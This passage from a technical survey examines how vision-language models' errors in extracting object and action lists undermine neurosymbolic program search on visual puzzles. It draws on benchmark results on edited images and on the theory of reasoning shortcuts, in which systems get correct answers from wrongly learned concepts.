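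The studies also gave the lists to different kinds of models. Vaishnav and Tammet included models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-Reasoning, while Wüst and colleagues used general-purpose VLMs. Only Wüst and colleagues compared each model's performance on the lists with its performance on the images.

To separate these influences, researchers would need to vary the lists and the reasoning method independently on the same puzzles. CLEVR-Hans3 would suit this experiment because software rendered its scenes, so correct lists should be easy to obtain. Wüst and colleagues' results already fill half of the table, with averages for their five models:

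| | The model reads the lists | A program search uses the lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Extracted lists** | 50.9% | 75.2% |
| **Correct lists** | to be measured | to be measured |

The correct lists should have the same format and vocabulary as the extracted ones, so that only their accuracy changes. If the models then scored far above 51%, bad lists would explain much of their failure. If they stayed near 51% while the search approached 100%, the failure would come from their reasoning. The gap between the columns might also shrink with correct lists, which would suggest the search does well partly because it tolerates errors. A third column for a strong current reasoning model would show whether the search still has an advantage.

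Wang and colleagues ran part of such an experiment on ACRE, a benchmark about cause and effect. Six demonstrations show objects on a board that may or may not light up, and the model must predict what new combinations will do. The weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, solved the puzzles in every row except the last.

| Who solves the puzzle | Who describes the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | nobody | 22.0% |
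| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | nobody | 93.0% |

Better descriptions raised the same model's accuracy by 48 points. This is strong evidence that poor extraction can hide fairly capable reasoning, at least on simple scenes. In a sample of 50 tasks, all nine errors that remained with GPT-4o's descriptions were reasoning errors. However, Wang and colleagues didn't vary the reasoning method. LLaVA-1.5 was also a poor extractor, so the gain would probably be smaller for a better one.

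### Raven's matrices with perfect attributes

Researchers had tried removing perception from another visual puzzle some years earlier. In Raven's progressive matrices, a standard intelligence test, the figures in each row of a three-by-three grid follow a rule, and the test-taker chooses the missing last figure. *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) separated perceiving each figure's attributes from reasoning about them.

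Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Towards Learning to Reason*, gave language models the correct shape, size and color of each figure as numbers. For example, the colors in one puzzle were:

8, 2, 6
1, 0, 1
8, 7, ?

The third number is the first minus the second, so the answer is 1. GPT-4 answered 6.

On 500 puzzles, GPT-4 scored 93.2% and Llama-3 70B 85.0%, while a specialized rule learner with only 480 trainable parameters scored 98.4%. The language models did worst on rules that required adding or subtracting, where GPT-4 predicted 73.6% of the values correctly and Llama-3 70B 45.0%, compared with at least 96% on every other type of rule.

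GPT-4 scored 56.0% when it had to pick from a list of possible answers and 74.8% when it filled in the missing values itself. A separate prompt for each attribute raised this to 91.4%, and a majority vote over seven attempts brought it to 93.2%, its best score. The attributes were correct every time, so the method of questioning alone made a difference of 37 points. A low score from a correct list therefore doesn't prove that a model can't do the reasoning.

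*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) warned that Raven test data had leaked into the training data of language models, so a model may score high partly because it remembers some answers.

Turning a picture into text can also make a puzzle harder. Wang and colleagues point out that people find grid puzzles much more difficult as rows of numbers than as colored squares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a text version of Raven's matrices built from characters and strings. In a pilot, nine people averaged only 43% on the multiple-choice format, compared with 12.5% for guessing. According to the paper, its image and text versions measure the same ability. But they use different puzzles, so the difference between a model's scores on the two wouldn't isolate the effect of perception.

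*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with models trained to reason at length. With one prompt per puzzle, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6%, or 92.6% at high reasoning effort, and DeepSeek R1 scored 80.6%. Both were also much better at arithmetic on larger puzzles, with ten columns and values up to 1,000, where o3-mini got 60.8% of the arithmetic values right, against 8.4% for GPT-4 with its best prompts. Both models date from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

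This study's more lasting contribution is its criticism of perfect attributes, which include only what matters to the puzzle and have values that are certain. A real extractor can't reliably provide either. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore added random, irrelevant attributes and replaced each definite value with probabilities, so that a figure's size might be "probably 5, possibly 4 or 6". On the larger puzzles without these changes, o3-mini at its standard effort had scored between 77% and 81%, and R1 between 82% and 84%. With both changes, o3-mini fell to 17.0% and R1 to 23.2%, not far above guessing. A version of the specialized rule learner, adapted to give less weight to attributes that fit no clear rule, still scored 88.0%.

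## How extraction goes wrong and how an error reaches the decision

Suppose a photograph shows a person carrying a blue surfboard up a beach, with two brown dogs alongside. Given a suitable vocabulary, an accurate extractor would write one list of objects and one of actions:

`[[surfboard, blue], [dog, brown], [dog, brown]]`

`[[carrying, person, surfboard]]`

The table shows six ways to misread this photograph. Each error invalidates only some of the tests that a program might run.

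| Error | Faulty list | A test that goes wrong | A test that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | `[[surfboard, blue], [dog, brown], [dog, brown], [dog, brown],` and so on without end | All of them, until something repairs the list | None |
| Omission | `[[dog, brown], [dog, brown]]` | Is there a surfboard? | Is there a dog? |
| Invention | `[[surfboard, blue], [dog, brown], [dog, brown], [umbrella, red]]` | Is there an umbrella? | Is there a surfboard? |
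| Property on the wrong object | `[[surfboard, brown], [dog, blue], [dog, brown]]` | Is there a blue surfboard? | Is anything blue? |
| Wrong action | `[[surfing, person, surfboard]]` | Is anyone carrying a surfboard? | Is there a surfboard? |
| Wrong count | `[[surfboard, blue], [dog, brown]]` | Are there exactly two dogs? | Is there a dog? |

A program can give the right answer from a faulty list if it never reads the faulty entry. The search that chooses the program lacks this protection because it tries many programs, which together read nearly every entry. An error in a query image's list can spoil one answer, while an error in a support image's list can change which rule the system adopts and so affect every later answer.

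### Broken lists and false lists

Malformed output is the easiest error to catch because software can't read the list. Wüst and colleagues measured how often each VLM wrote lists that their software could read. The table gives each model's lowest rate across the five datasets.

| Model | Object lists | Action lists |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.99 (CLEVR-Hans3) | 1.00 |
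| Qwen3-VL | 0.97 (COCOLogic) | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.94 (COCOLogic) | 0.97 (COCOLogic) |
| Kimi-VL | 0.87 (COCOLogic) | 0.73 (Bongard-RWR) |

Kimi-VL's rate of 0.73 means that about three of the 12 support images in a typical Bongard-RWR task had a broken action list. Usually the model had got stuck in a loop, repeating entries without ever closing the list. The system repairs such lists automatically, but Wüst and colleagues warn that the repaired lists are often less informative and may contain invented content. Unless the system also keeps the original output, a reader can't tell a repaired list from an intact one. Repetition could be especially harmful on COCOLogic, where programs can count objects. If a repaired list keeps six copies of `[dog, brown]`, the program will count six dogs.

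A high parse rate shows that the object lists are formatted correctly, but it is very little evidence that their content is correct. InternVL3-8B wrote readable object lists for 99% of the CLEVR-Hans3 images, but the lists often left out size, even though the model had proposed `small` and `large` for the vocabulary.

Wüst and colleagues describe this as leaving out properties "despite perceiving them". The vocabulary the model proposed is weak evidence for that, because it chose the words after seeing all the images together. It might notice that sizes vary across a set without being able to tell which cube in a given image is the small one. The repair described earlier, in which direct questions about size raised accuracy to 96%, is better evidence. The model could evidently judge size when asked, but often left it out when filling in a list.

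### What a missing entry means

A program treats anything missing from the list as absent from the photograph. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. It is reasonable for a train timetable, because unlisted trains don't run, but an extractor's list was never meant to be complete.

The instructions for `get_objects` make the problem worse. In the table-and-cup example from the first section, the object words are `bicycle`, `lamp`, `table` and `cup`, the properties are `green`, `broken`, `wooden` and `white`, and the correct output is an empty list because neither object has a listed property. Now suppose the search has settled on the rule "no cup":

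`(not (exists_object (get_objects IMG) cup))`

On this picture, the program runs as follows:

1. `get_objects` returns an empty list.
2. `exists_object` looks for `cup`, doesn't find it, and returns false.
3. `not` turns false into true.
4. The system accepts the picture as one without a cup.

Every step is correct by its own definition, but the cup is in plain view. If someone replaced `cup` with `lamp`, the program would run the same way and produce the same empty list, but its answer would be right because there is no lamp.

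The answer also depends on the cup's color, which the rule never mentions. If the cup were white, the extractor would write `[cup, white]` and the program would correctly reject the picture. So `exists_object` with `cup` tests for a cup that has at least one of four properties, and "no cup" can mean that there are cups but they are all blue. Someone who reads the program but not the prompt has no reason to suspect this.

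VLMs may not follow the example consistently, either. The list that Wüst and colleagues print for the birthday photograph includes `[birthday cake]` with no property, which the table-and-cup example would rule out. If an extractor sometimes keeps objects without properties and sometimes drops them, a missing word doesn't mean the same thing in every image.

Action lists have a milder version of the problem. One example in the prompt for `get_actions` shows a person eating at a restaurant, with only `swimming`, `flying` and `cooking` to choose from. The correct output is again an empty list, which is accurate about all three words and misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that nothing is happening.

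The two kinds of list can also disagree. Because `get_actions` receives the image and the object words rather than the finished object list, it could output `[reading, person, book]` for an image whose object list contains no book. This would be a useful warning because a reader could spot the contradiction without looking at the photograph. The program doesn't check for such contradictions and uses whichever list its functions name.

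### How much of an error gets through

If extraction misses a surfboard, the test "there is a surfboard" wrongly fails, and the negated test "there is no surfboard", which uses `not`, wrongly succeeds. If extraction invents a surfboard, the first test wrongly succeeds and the negated test wrongly fails.

When a rule combines two tests, the connecting word determines how many errors reach the answer. Suppose the extractor overlooks 5% of the things that are there and invents 5% of the things that aren't, independently for each word. The chance of a wrong answer is then:

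| What the photograph shows | `and` | `or` | `xor` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both things | 9.75% | 0.25% | 9.50% |
| One of the two | 4.75% | 4.75% | 9.50% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.50% |

A program that uses `and` is unlikely to misjudge a photograph that lacks both things, because the extractor would have to wrongly report both. With `xor`, which means "one or the other but not both", a single error always reverses the answer, and only a second error can cancel the first. The dog-or-car rule from COCOLogic uses `xor`. If the extractor misses the dog, the program wrongly accepts a photograph that shows a dog and a car, and wrongly rejects one that shows a dog but no car.

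### Error rates on ordinary photographs

Researchers no longer learn much by asking current VLMs whether a common object is in an ordinary photograph. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes performance on POPE and AMBER, two older tests for invented content, as nearly saturated.

Models have more trouble with actions than with objects. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) compared four models on 1,500 images, each with one question about an object and one about an action that relates two things. Every model scored above 90% accuracy on the object questions and about 15% lower on the action questions. Since both questions concerned the same images, cluttered or blurry pictures can't explain the difference. An entry such as `[carrying, person, surfboard]` therefore deserves more suspicion than `[surfboard, blue]`.

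One likely reason is that a model can often guess the action from the object. *MoHallBench* (2026), a test for models that take video, measures how strongly an object *o* suggests a verb *v* by their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*o*, *v*) = log [P(*v* ∣ *o*) / P(*v*)].

The value is positive if the verb occurs more often with the object than overall. If surfing made up 2% of all actions but 60% of the actions that involve a surfboard, the ratio would be 30. MoHallBench tests for errors with clips where the real action is among the less common half for its object, so a model that relies on the usual pairing will get them wrong. It does the same for 15 types of scene, because a beach can suggest surfing even if nobody is in the water.

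This matters for Bongard problems about people and objects because a well-made puzzle often depends on the less common action. In the "carry surfboard" task, an extractor that writes `surfing` for every beach with a surfboard would remove the difference between the two sets.

When a system misses an object, it can also miss the actions that involve it. *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) describes a photograph of a person holding and reading a book, in which the first search for objects missed the book. A system that looks for actions only among the objects it has already found would have missed both actions. The paper's system searched again for objects that the likely actions would require, found the book, and then gave the holding action a score of 0.99.

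### When the photograph contradicts what is typical

To find out whether a model reports what is in the image or what is usually there, researchers edit one detail so that the two differ. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has 554 pairs of images, each showing a normal subject and the same subject with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also compares original and edited images, and includes questions about whether something exists. The last column gives the share of all answers on edited images that were wrong because they gave the typical answer.

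| Task | Model | Correct, original images | Correct, edited images | Typical answer, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | GPT-5 | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Existence (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.8% | 62.3% | 36.2% |
| Counting (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Counting (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
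| Counting parts (Alzahrani and colleagues) | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |

People answered 98.9% of Alzahrani and colleagues' questions correctly on the normal images and 97.5% on the edited ones, so the edits were easy to see. In 77% of their errors on the edited images, the models gave the typical number. If they had simply counted badly, their wrong answers should have been scattered over several numbers. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, found a similar pattern in five models from 2025. The models recognized and counted familiar subjects perfectly in unaltered images but averaged 17% accuracy when counting in altered ones. All five, for example, said a five-legged puma had four legs.

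These results also show that a model's score on normal images is a poor measure of its ability to count. A model that recognizes a puma and has learned that pumas have four legs will give the right number for every normal puma without counting. An accurate entry in a list may likewise come from prior knowledge rather than from the image.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested where the typical answer comes from. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name in the prompt wasn't the trigger. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognizing the subject is at least part of the cause. The models gave the typical number in 64–67% of cases when the edit had removed a part, but in only 22–36% when it had added one. An object list is therefore especially likely to include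 expected parts that are missing from the image, such as the fourth leg of a three-legged chair.

Yin and colleagues provide rates for more kinds of entry. Their 1,799 questions concern images that violate common sense, such as a fox with square ears. GPT-4.1 was among the better models:

| What the question asks about | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or foreign parts | 50% | 87% |
| Attributes such as shape, size and color | 48% | 84% |
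| Position | 39% | 88% |
| Number | 19% | 89% |

People missed more than a tenth of these questions, so some of the images or questions must be unclear. That still leaves a gap of 36 to 70 points.

Error rates on ordinary images are the better guide for someone extracting lists from holiday photographs, which seldom show anything like a fox with square ears. But people often inspect a system's reasoning because something unusual has happened, and the results on edited images suggest that lists are least accurate in those cases. Each test question also covered only one detail, which tells a model where to look. An extractor has to fill in a whole list without that help, so it could make errors more often.

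### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

Extractors vary widely in how accurately they count objects in ordinary photographs, so the choice of extractor matters a great deal. The *Object Counting Benchmark*, run by the computer-vision company Roboflow and last updated in November 2026, includes tasks such as counting the capsules left in a blister pack. Claude Fable 5.2 got 92.8% of the counts right, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%, Qwen4 Max about 80%, Kimi K2.6 57%, and an experimental vision version of DeepSeek V4 Flash 46%. Even the best of these miscounts about one image in 14.

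On edited images, using a stronger model helps less reliably. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better within most open model families. But Claude Sonnet 5, which scored highest of all 16 models on normal images (96.9%), scored 47.5% on the edited ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, moving from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to the 32-billion version raised accuracy on existence from 31.9% to 74.4% but lowered accuracy on counting from 14.8% to 13.0%.

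Longer reasoning isn't a dependable fix. On Alzahrani and colleagues' edited images, it raised accuracy by an average of only 3.8 points across four models. Yin and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made them less accurate, and that the typical answer became more likely as the reasoning went on. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. But all these tests predate the models at the top of Roboflow's ranking, and the gap may have narrowed since.

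A newer test covers stronger models but doesn't use edited images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols.

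The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and it depends on how many of the questions test vision. Kelly and colleagues also selected their original questions for difficulty, keeping only those that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Still, the figure shows that when recent models fail at something simple, the cause is usually an error in perceiving the image. A system that leaves the logic to a program still relies on the VLM for perception.

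One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. If `steaming` were the only listed property that fits any mug, an extractor that followed the table-and-cup example would leave the mugs without steam out of the object list, even with perfect vision.

Vision-Language Programs stores its lists, so a single run does not show how much they vary between extractions. Repeating the whole run may put the errors on different images and lead the search to choose a different rule.

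### From one entry to twelve images

Even when errors are rare, the chance that a list contains at least one grows with its length. If each entry is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, a list of *n* entries is entirely correct with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% accuracy per entry, a ten-entry list is entirely correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

This figure overstates the problem, because a program doesn't need the whole list to be correct. The search needs only the word that defines the true rule to be correct in every support image. With 12 images, the extractor reads that word correctly every time with probability 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. If the rule depends on two words, as in the birthday task, the extractor must get 24 readings right.

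| Accuracy per entry | Ten-entry list fully correct | One word correct in all 12 images | Two words correct in all 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 89% | 79% |
| 95% | 60% | 54% | 29% |
| 90% | 35% | 28% | 8% |
| 80% | 11% | 7% | 0.5% |

The last row is not far-fetched for actions, given the results above.

The search can still choose the true rule after one misreading, as long as no other program fits more images. At 95% accuracy, a true rule with one word fits all 12 images 54% of the time, 11 of them 34% of the time, and 10 or fewer 12% of the time. Any false rule that happens to fit all 12 will beat a true one that fits 11. More images make this less likely. With 100 images, the true rule will almost never fit them all, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.6%, but few false rules will come close to the 95 it is expected to fit.

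### What changes when errors go together

In practice, errors are rarely independent, and the same 95% average can produce very different numbers of fully correct lists. Suppose a tenth of the photographs are so dark that the extractor gets only half the entries right, and it makes no mistakes on the rest. The average is still 95%, but 90% of ten-entry lists are fully correct, compared with 60% if errors were independent. A reader who knows which photographs are dark can find the errors by checking those lists.

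Errors are worse when they are concentrated in one word. Suppose the extractor always reads 19 of the 20 words in the vocabulary correctly and always gets the other one wrong. Its average accuracy is again 95%. The search gets perfect information if the rule uses one of the 19 words, but wrong information in every image if the rule uses the twentieth. Adding images helps a lot against independent errors but does not help here. The tendency to give the typical answer produces errors of this type, because a model that reports four legs for one five-legged puma will probably do the same for the next.

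If the extractor consistently uses the wrong word, the search can adapt to it. The answers are then correct, but the rule misleads anyone who reads it. If the error depends on the background, the program may work on the support images and fail on new ones. Errors do the most damage when they occur mainly on one side of the puzzle, as in the earlier example where the extractor missed candles at dinners but not at parties, because the search will use the error to tell the two sides apart.

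Different models can also make the same error, so their agreement is only limited reassurance that an answer is right. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a photograph of people around a light aircraft in a hangar, where open access panels show that they are crew preparing it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered, on all three attempts, that the people were visitors examining the aircraft. If the three models made independent errors 5% of the time, all three would be wrong about the same image only once in 8,000 cases. Elorian, an AI company, presumably chose its examples because the models failed on them, so they don't show how often models share an error.

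### Tracing an error to one photograph

Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that extraction errors limit their system too, but respond that, unlike an end-to-end VLM, it "enables tracing errors to individual images". This is a real advantage in favorable cases, such as the earlier example of the birthday cake that was missing from the list.

The program also reduces how much a reader has to check, in a way that no free-form explanation does. If twelve support images each have an object list and an action list with ten entries per list, there are 240 entries in total. If the rule tests for a single word, the reader only has to check whether each image's lists correctly include or omit that word, which takes 12 checks.

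But someone first has to know that the answer is wrong. A label shows this when the image has one, but a new photograph may not, and a false list will agree with the false answer. The reader would then have to compare the list with the photograph without any sign that something is wrong, and an omission is easy to miss because there is no entry to check.

An error is also harder to trace if it has changed the rule. Suppose extraction misses a surfboard in one of 12 support images, so that the true rule fits only 11 of them and a false rule fits all 12. The system adopts the false rule, and a reader who runs it finds no support image on which it fails. To find the missing surfboard, the reader would have to think of the true rule, run that too, and see which image it gets wrong. This takes seconds for someone who already suspects the true rule, because the lists are stored, but other readers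 have nothing to point them to the error.

Some faults are visible only across many lists. When InternVL3-8B left out `small`, a single list without the word would have looked unremarkable. Similarly, if an extractor always gets a particular word wrong, the list for each photograph shows a separate small mistake, and only a reader who looks at several lists will see that the mistakes have the same cause.

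## Why correct answers do not prove that the words or the rule are right

A system can classify every labeled image correctly even if its list or its rule is wrong, and without a wrong answer, people have no reason to look for the fault. The possible errors depend on which part of the system learns from the answers. If the rule is fixed and the extractor learns its concepts from correct answers, the concepts can take on the wrong meanings. If the words are ready-made and the system searches for a rule, as in Vision-Language Programs, it can find a wrong rule that happens to fit the labeled images.

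### Correct sums from misread digits

Marconato and colleagues use handwritten digits to explain the problem of wrong meanings. A network classifies two digits separately, and a fixed rule adds the results. Training corrects only the sum. The smallest version has two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5.

The network can read the 4 and the 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. It can read the 3 and the 2 in six ways, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. So 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the training data, and only one of them is intended. In another, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It gets both training sums right (3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5), but it would answer 7 for 4 + 2, because it would add 3 and 4.

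More information rules out some of the 60:

| What the network learns from | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, with different names required for different digits | 36 |
| The two sums, and which digit of each pair is larger | 15 |
| The two sums, and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The two sums, and the two products | 4 |
| The two sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

The last row is Marconato and colleagues' own solution. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read a 5 correctly. Then 4 + 5 = 9 determines the 4, 5 + 3 = 8 the 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 the 2. They also mistakenly state that the two products would leave only the intended reading. Multiplication ignores order, as addition does, so the network could still swap the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2.

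### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still yields correct answers. For example, the self-driving car from the first section has a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, the car will still always stop when it should, because either one is enough to make it stop. Even training data with every combination of pedestrians and lights can't reveal the swap.

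An extractor that has swapped two concepts becomes dangerous when someone reuses it with another rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If the extractor has swapped red lights and pedestrians, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

To define this exactly, write *c* for the true values of all the concepts in an image and α(*c*) for the values that the extractor reports. A correct extractor has α(*c*) = *c* for every *c*. A reasoning shortcut is any other α that the extractor can learn and for which

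*f*(α(*c*)) = *f*(*c*) for every combination *c* in the training data,

where *f* is the fixed rule. A shortcut is *deterministic* if the extractor always reports the same values for the same *c*, instead of spreading probability over several. If the image settles the concept values and these settle the answer, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

Σ 1[*f*(α(*c*)) = *f*(*c*) for every *c* in *S*] − 1.

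The sum runs over every deterministic α that the extractor can learn. *S* is the set of combinations in the training data, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the correct α from the count, which leaves 59 shortcuts for the two digit sums.

The number of shortcuts grows very quickly as more combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. If *M* combinations do, a sufficiently flexible extractor can report each of them as any of the *M*, which multiplies the number of possible mappings by *Mᴹ*. Three combinations of pedestrian and red light lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so excluding the correct mapping leaves 3³ · 1¹ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. Adding a concept for green lights, and requiring a green light to go, makes seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop" and raises the number of shortcuts to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

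A system can also satisfy a rule without learning one of the concepts in it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this for rules of the form "if P, then Q". An extractor trained to satisfy "if someone is surfing, there is a surfboard" could do so by never reporting surfing, even if it hadn't learned to recognize surfboards.

Shortcuts differ from leakage, because the swapped `red_light` carries no extra information. It has the wrong meaning.

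### When correct answers guarantee correct concepts

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training data, what the extractor can learn, and what else the training rewards. Changing any of these can remove shortcuts.

Suppose an extractor learns its concepts through the COCOLogic rule "a dog or a car but not both". If it can learn any mapping α from the true concepts to the reported ones, there are 2² · 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts. If it has to detect dogs and cars separately, so that its report about one can't depend on the other, the only shortcut left is to report each object exactly when it is absent. For a photograph of a dog alone, the extractor then lists only a car, and the answer is still "yes". Changing the question to "how many of the two are there?" removes this last shortcut, because a photograph with neither would give 2 instead of 0.

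If the count is zero, perfect answers guarantee correct concepts under one further condition, which Marconato and colleagues call extremality. Roughly, a system must become less confident in its answer when it hedges between two combinations of concepts that imply different answers. Systems that combine concepts by ordinary probability meet this condition.

Another guarantee covers systems that apply one extractor to each of *k* inputs, as in the digit example. It requires that when all the inputs have the same value, the rule gives a different answer for each value. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all differ. "One or the other but not both" does not, because two zeros and two ones both give "no". When the condition fails, a system can misread every concept and still get every answer right. When it holds, the share of misread concepts is at most on the order of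 the label error to the power 1/*k*. For two digits this is a square root, so a label error of 1% can come with a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant.

This guarantee needs suitable training data. In the two digit sums, the rule is addition, which meets the condition, but 59 shortcuts remain because no training example repeats a digit.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, look for ways to check a task before training a system on it. In one of their examples, four kinds of image stand for the digits 0 to 3, each kind for a different digit. The only other constraints are that the first and fourth add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. If the second kind is labeled as 1, the third must be 2, which leaves two assignments. The paper gives four, which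 is correct only if two kinds of image may share a digit. Labeling the first kind as well leaves one assignment.

In favorable cases like this one, a few labels rule out many shortcuts, but in the worst case someone has to label every kind of image whose meaning is still undetermined. Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always fast on large tasks. Checking whether any two concepts can be swapped isn't enough, because three or more may be able to exchange meanings in a cycle even when no two can swap.

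Labeling the concepts themselves is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. If only some combinations of concepts are labeled, an extractor flexible enough to treat each combination separately could learn those correctly and still misread the rest. In the driving case, adding the rule that a light can't be red and green at once takes less work. An extractor that calls a pedestrian a red light would break this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light.

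### How often trained extractors get the right answer from the wrong symbols

The theory shows that shortcuts are possible, but not how common they are. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared extractors trained through a program with pretrained models that they only prompted. For the questions that only the trained system got right, they checked how often it had reported the true symbols.

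| Task | Accuracy of trained system compared with prompted one | True symbols when only the trained system was right |
|---|---|---|
| Family relations described in text (CLUTRR) | −39 points | 0% |
| Plant species from photographs of leaves | +31 points | 16% |
| Questions about CLEVR scenes | −15 points | 14% |

The leaves are the most interesting case because training seemed to help so much. The program identified the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. In most cases checked, the trained extractor reached the right species with features that people didn't see in the photograph.

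These percentages don't show how often trained extractors use false symbols in general, because Stein and colleagues looked only at questions the prompted system had failed. That selection favors cases where the true symbols lead to a wrong answer. In their CLUTRR example, the prompted model extracted the facts correctly, but the program couldn't deduce the relationship from them. The trained system invented a false fact and got the answer right. People also agreed so little about leaf texture that their judgments of it are almost meaningless.

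### What changes when nobody trains the extractor

In Vision-Language Programs, the extractor is a pretrained VLM that is never trained on the task's labels. This removes the cause of the shortcuts described so far, because training on the task can't change the meaning of `candles` to get better answers. The VLM learned the word from a huge number of images and captions, and a model that confused candles with cakes would do badly on many of them. Marconato and colleagues therefore expect pretraining to have some of the effect of concept labels and of training on many tasks at once.

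They also warn that pretrained models fail to identify some basic visual concepts, and they cite Stein and colleagues' "symbol hallucination" as a problem of prompted language models. But Stein and colleagues' percentages are for extractors trained through a program. It is still unclear whether pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the theory assumes a fixed rule and an extractor trained on the answers. The theory would apply if someone fine-tuned the VLM on a task's answers through a fixed program.

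The labels no longer change what a word means, but they still determine which words end up in the rule, so the search can select a word that the VLM habitually misuses. A reader would then see correct answers and an ordinary English word, just as they would with a trained shortcut.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn both the concepts and the rule. In such systems, a wrong concept and a wrong rule can cancel out and still give correct answers, which the paper calls a joint reasoning shortcut. In one task, the system must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd then even. Suppose it has learned to report 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. The rule "subtract the second from the first" then gives 0, 0 and 1, all correct.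 But for an even digit followed by an odd one, which never occurred in training, it gives −1 instead of 1.

Those reports of odd and even are accurate, so the mistake is entirely in the rule. Even concept labels, the best remedy for wrong meanings, may therefore not lead to the right rule. Vision-Language Programs has a similar problem, because its words are largely settled before the search begins.

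### Programs that fit for the wrong reason

In the "carry surfboard" task, the search with InternVL3-14B returned this program in one run, with both 12 and 20 support images:

`(exists_action (get_actions IMG) holding)`

The rule accepts a photograph of someone holding anything, such as an umbrella or a phone. Wüst and colleagues report in their supplement that it classified every support image correctly. In the main paper they give 96% for 20 images, but a single set of 20 can't produce that figure, because 19 correct answers would be 95% and 20 would be 100%.

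They attribute such shortcuts to the puzzles, which contain few difficult negative images and some ambiguous concepts. That is part of the explanation, but the system's method for breaking ties probably contributes. Suppose `holding` is on all six positive lists and no negative one, so that its weight is 1. The negative images show people surfing or standing near boards, so `surfboard` is on all 12 lists and its weight is 6/6 · 6/12 = 0.5. If all functions carry the same weight, the candidates compare as follows:

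| Program tests for | Correct on 12 support images | Product of word weights |
|---|---|---|
| `holding` | 12 | 1.0 |
| `holding` with `surfboard` | 12 | 0.5 |

The vaguer program wins the tie because every image contains a surfboard. A negative image of someone holding something else would change this, but more negative images of the same kind wouldn't.

Some of the 100 images in the larger experiment may have been like that, because the program then named the surfboard:

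`(or (exists_action_with_object (get_actions IMG) holding surfboard) (exists_action_with_object (get_actions IMG) standing surfboard))`

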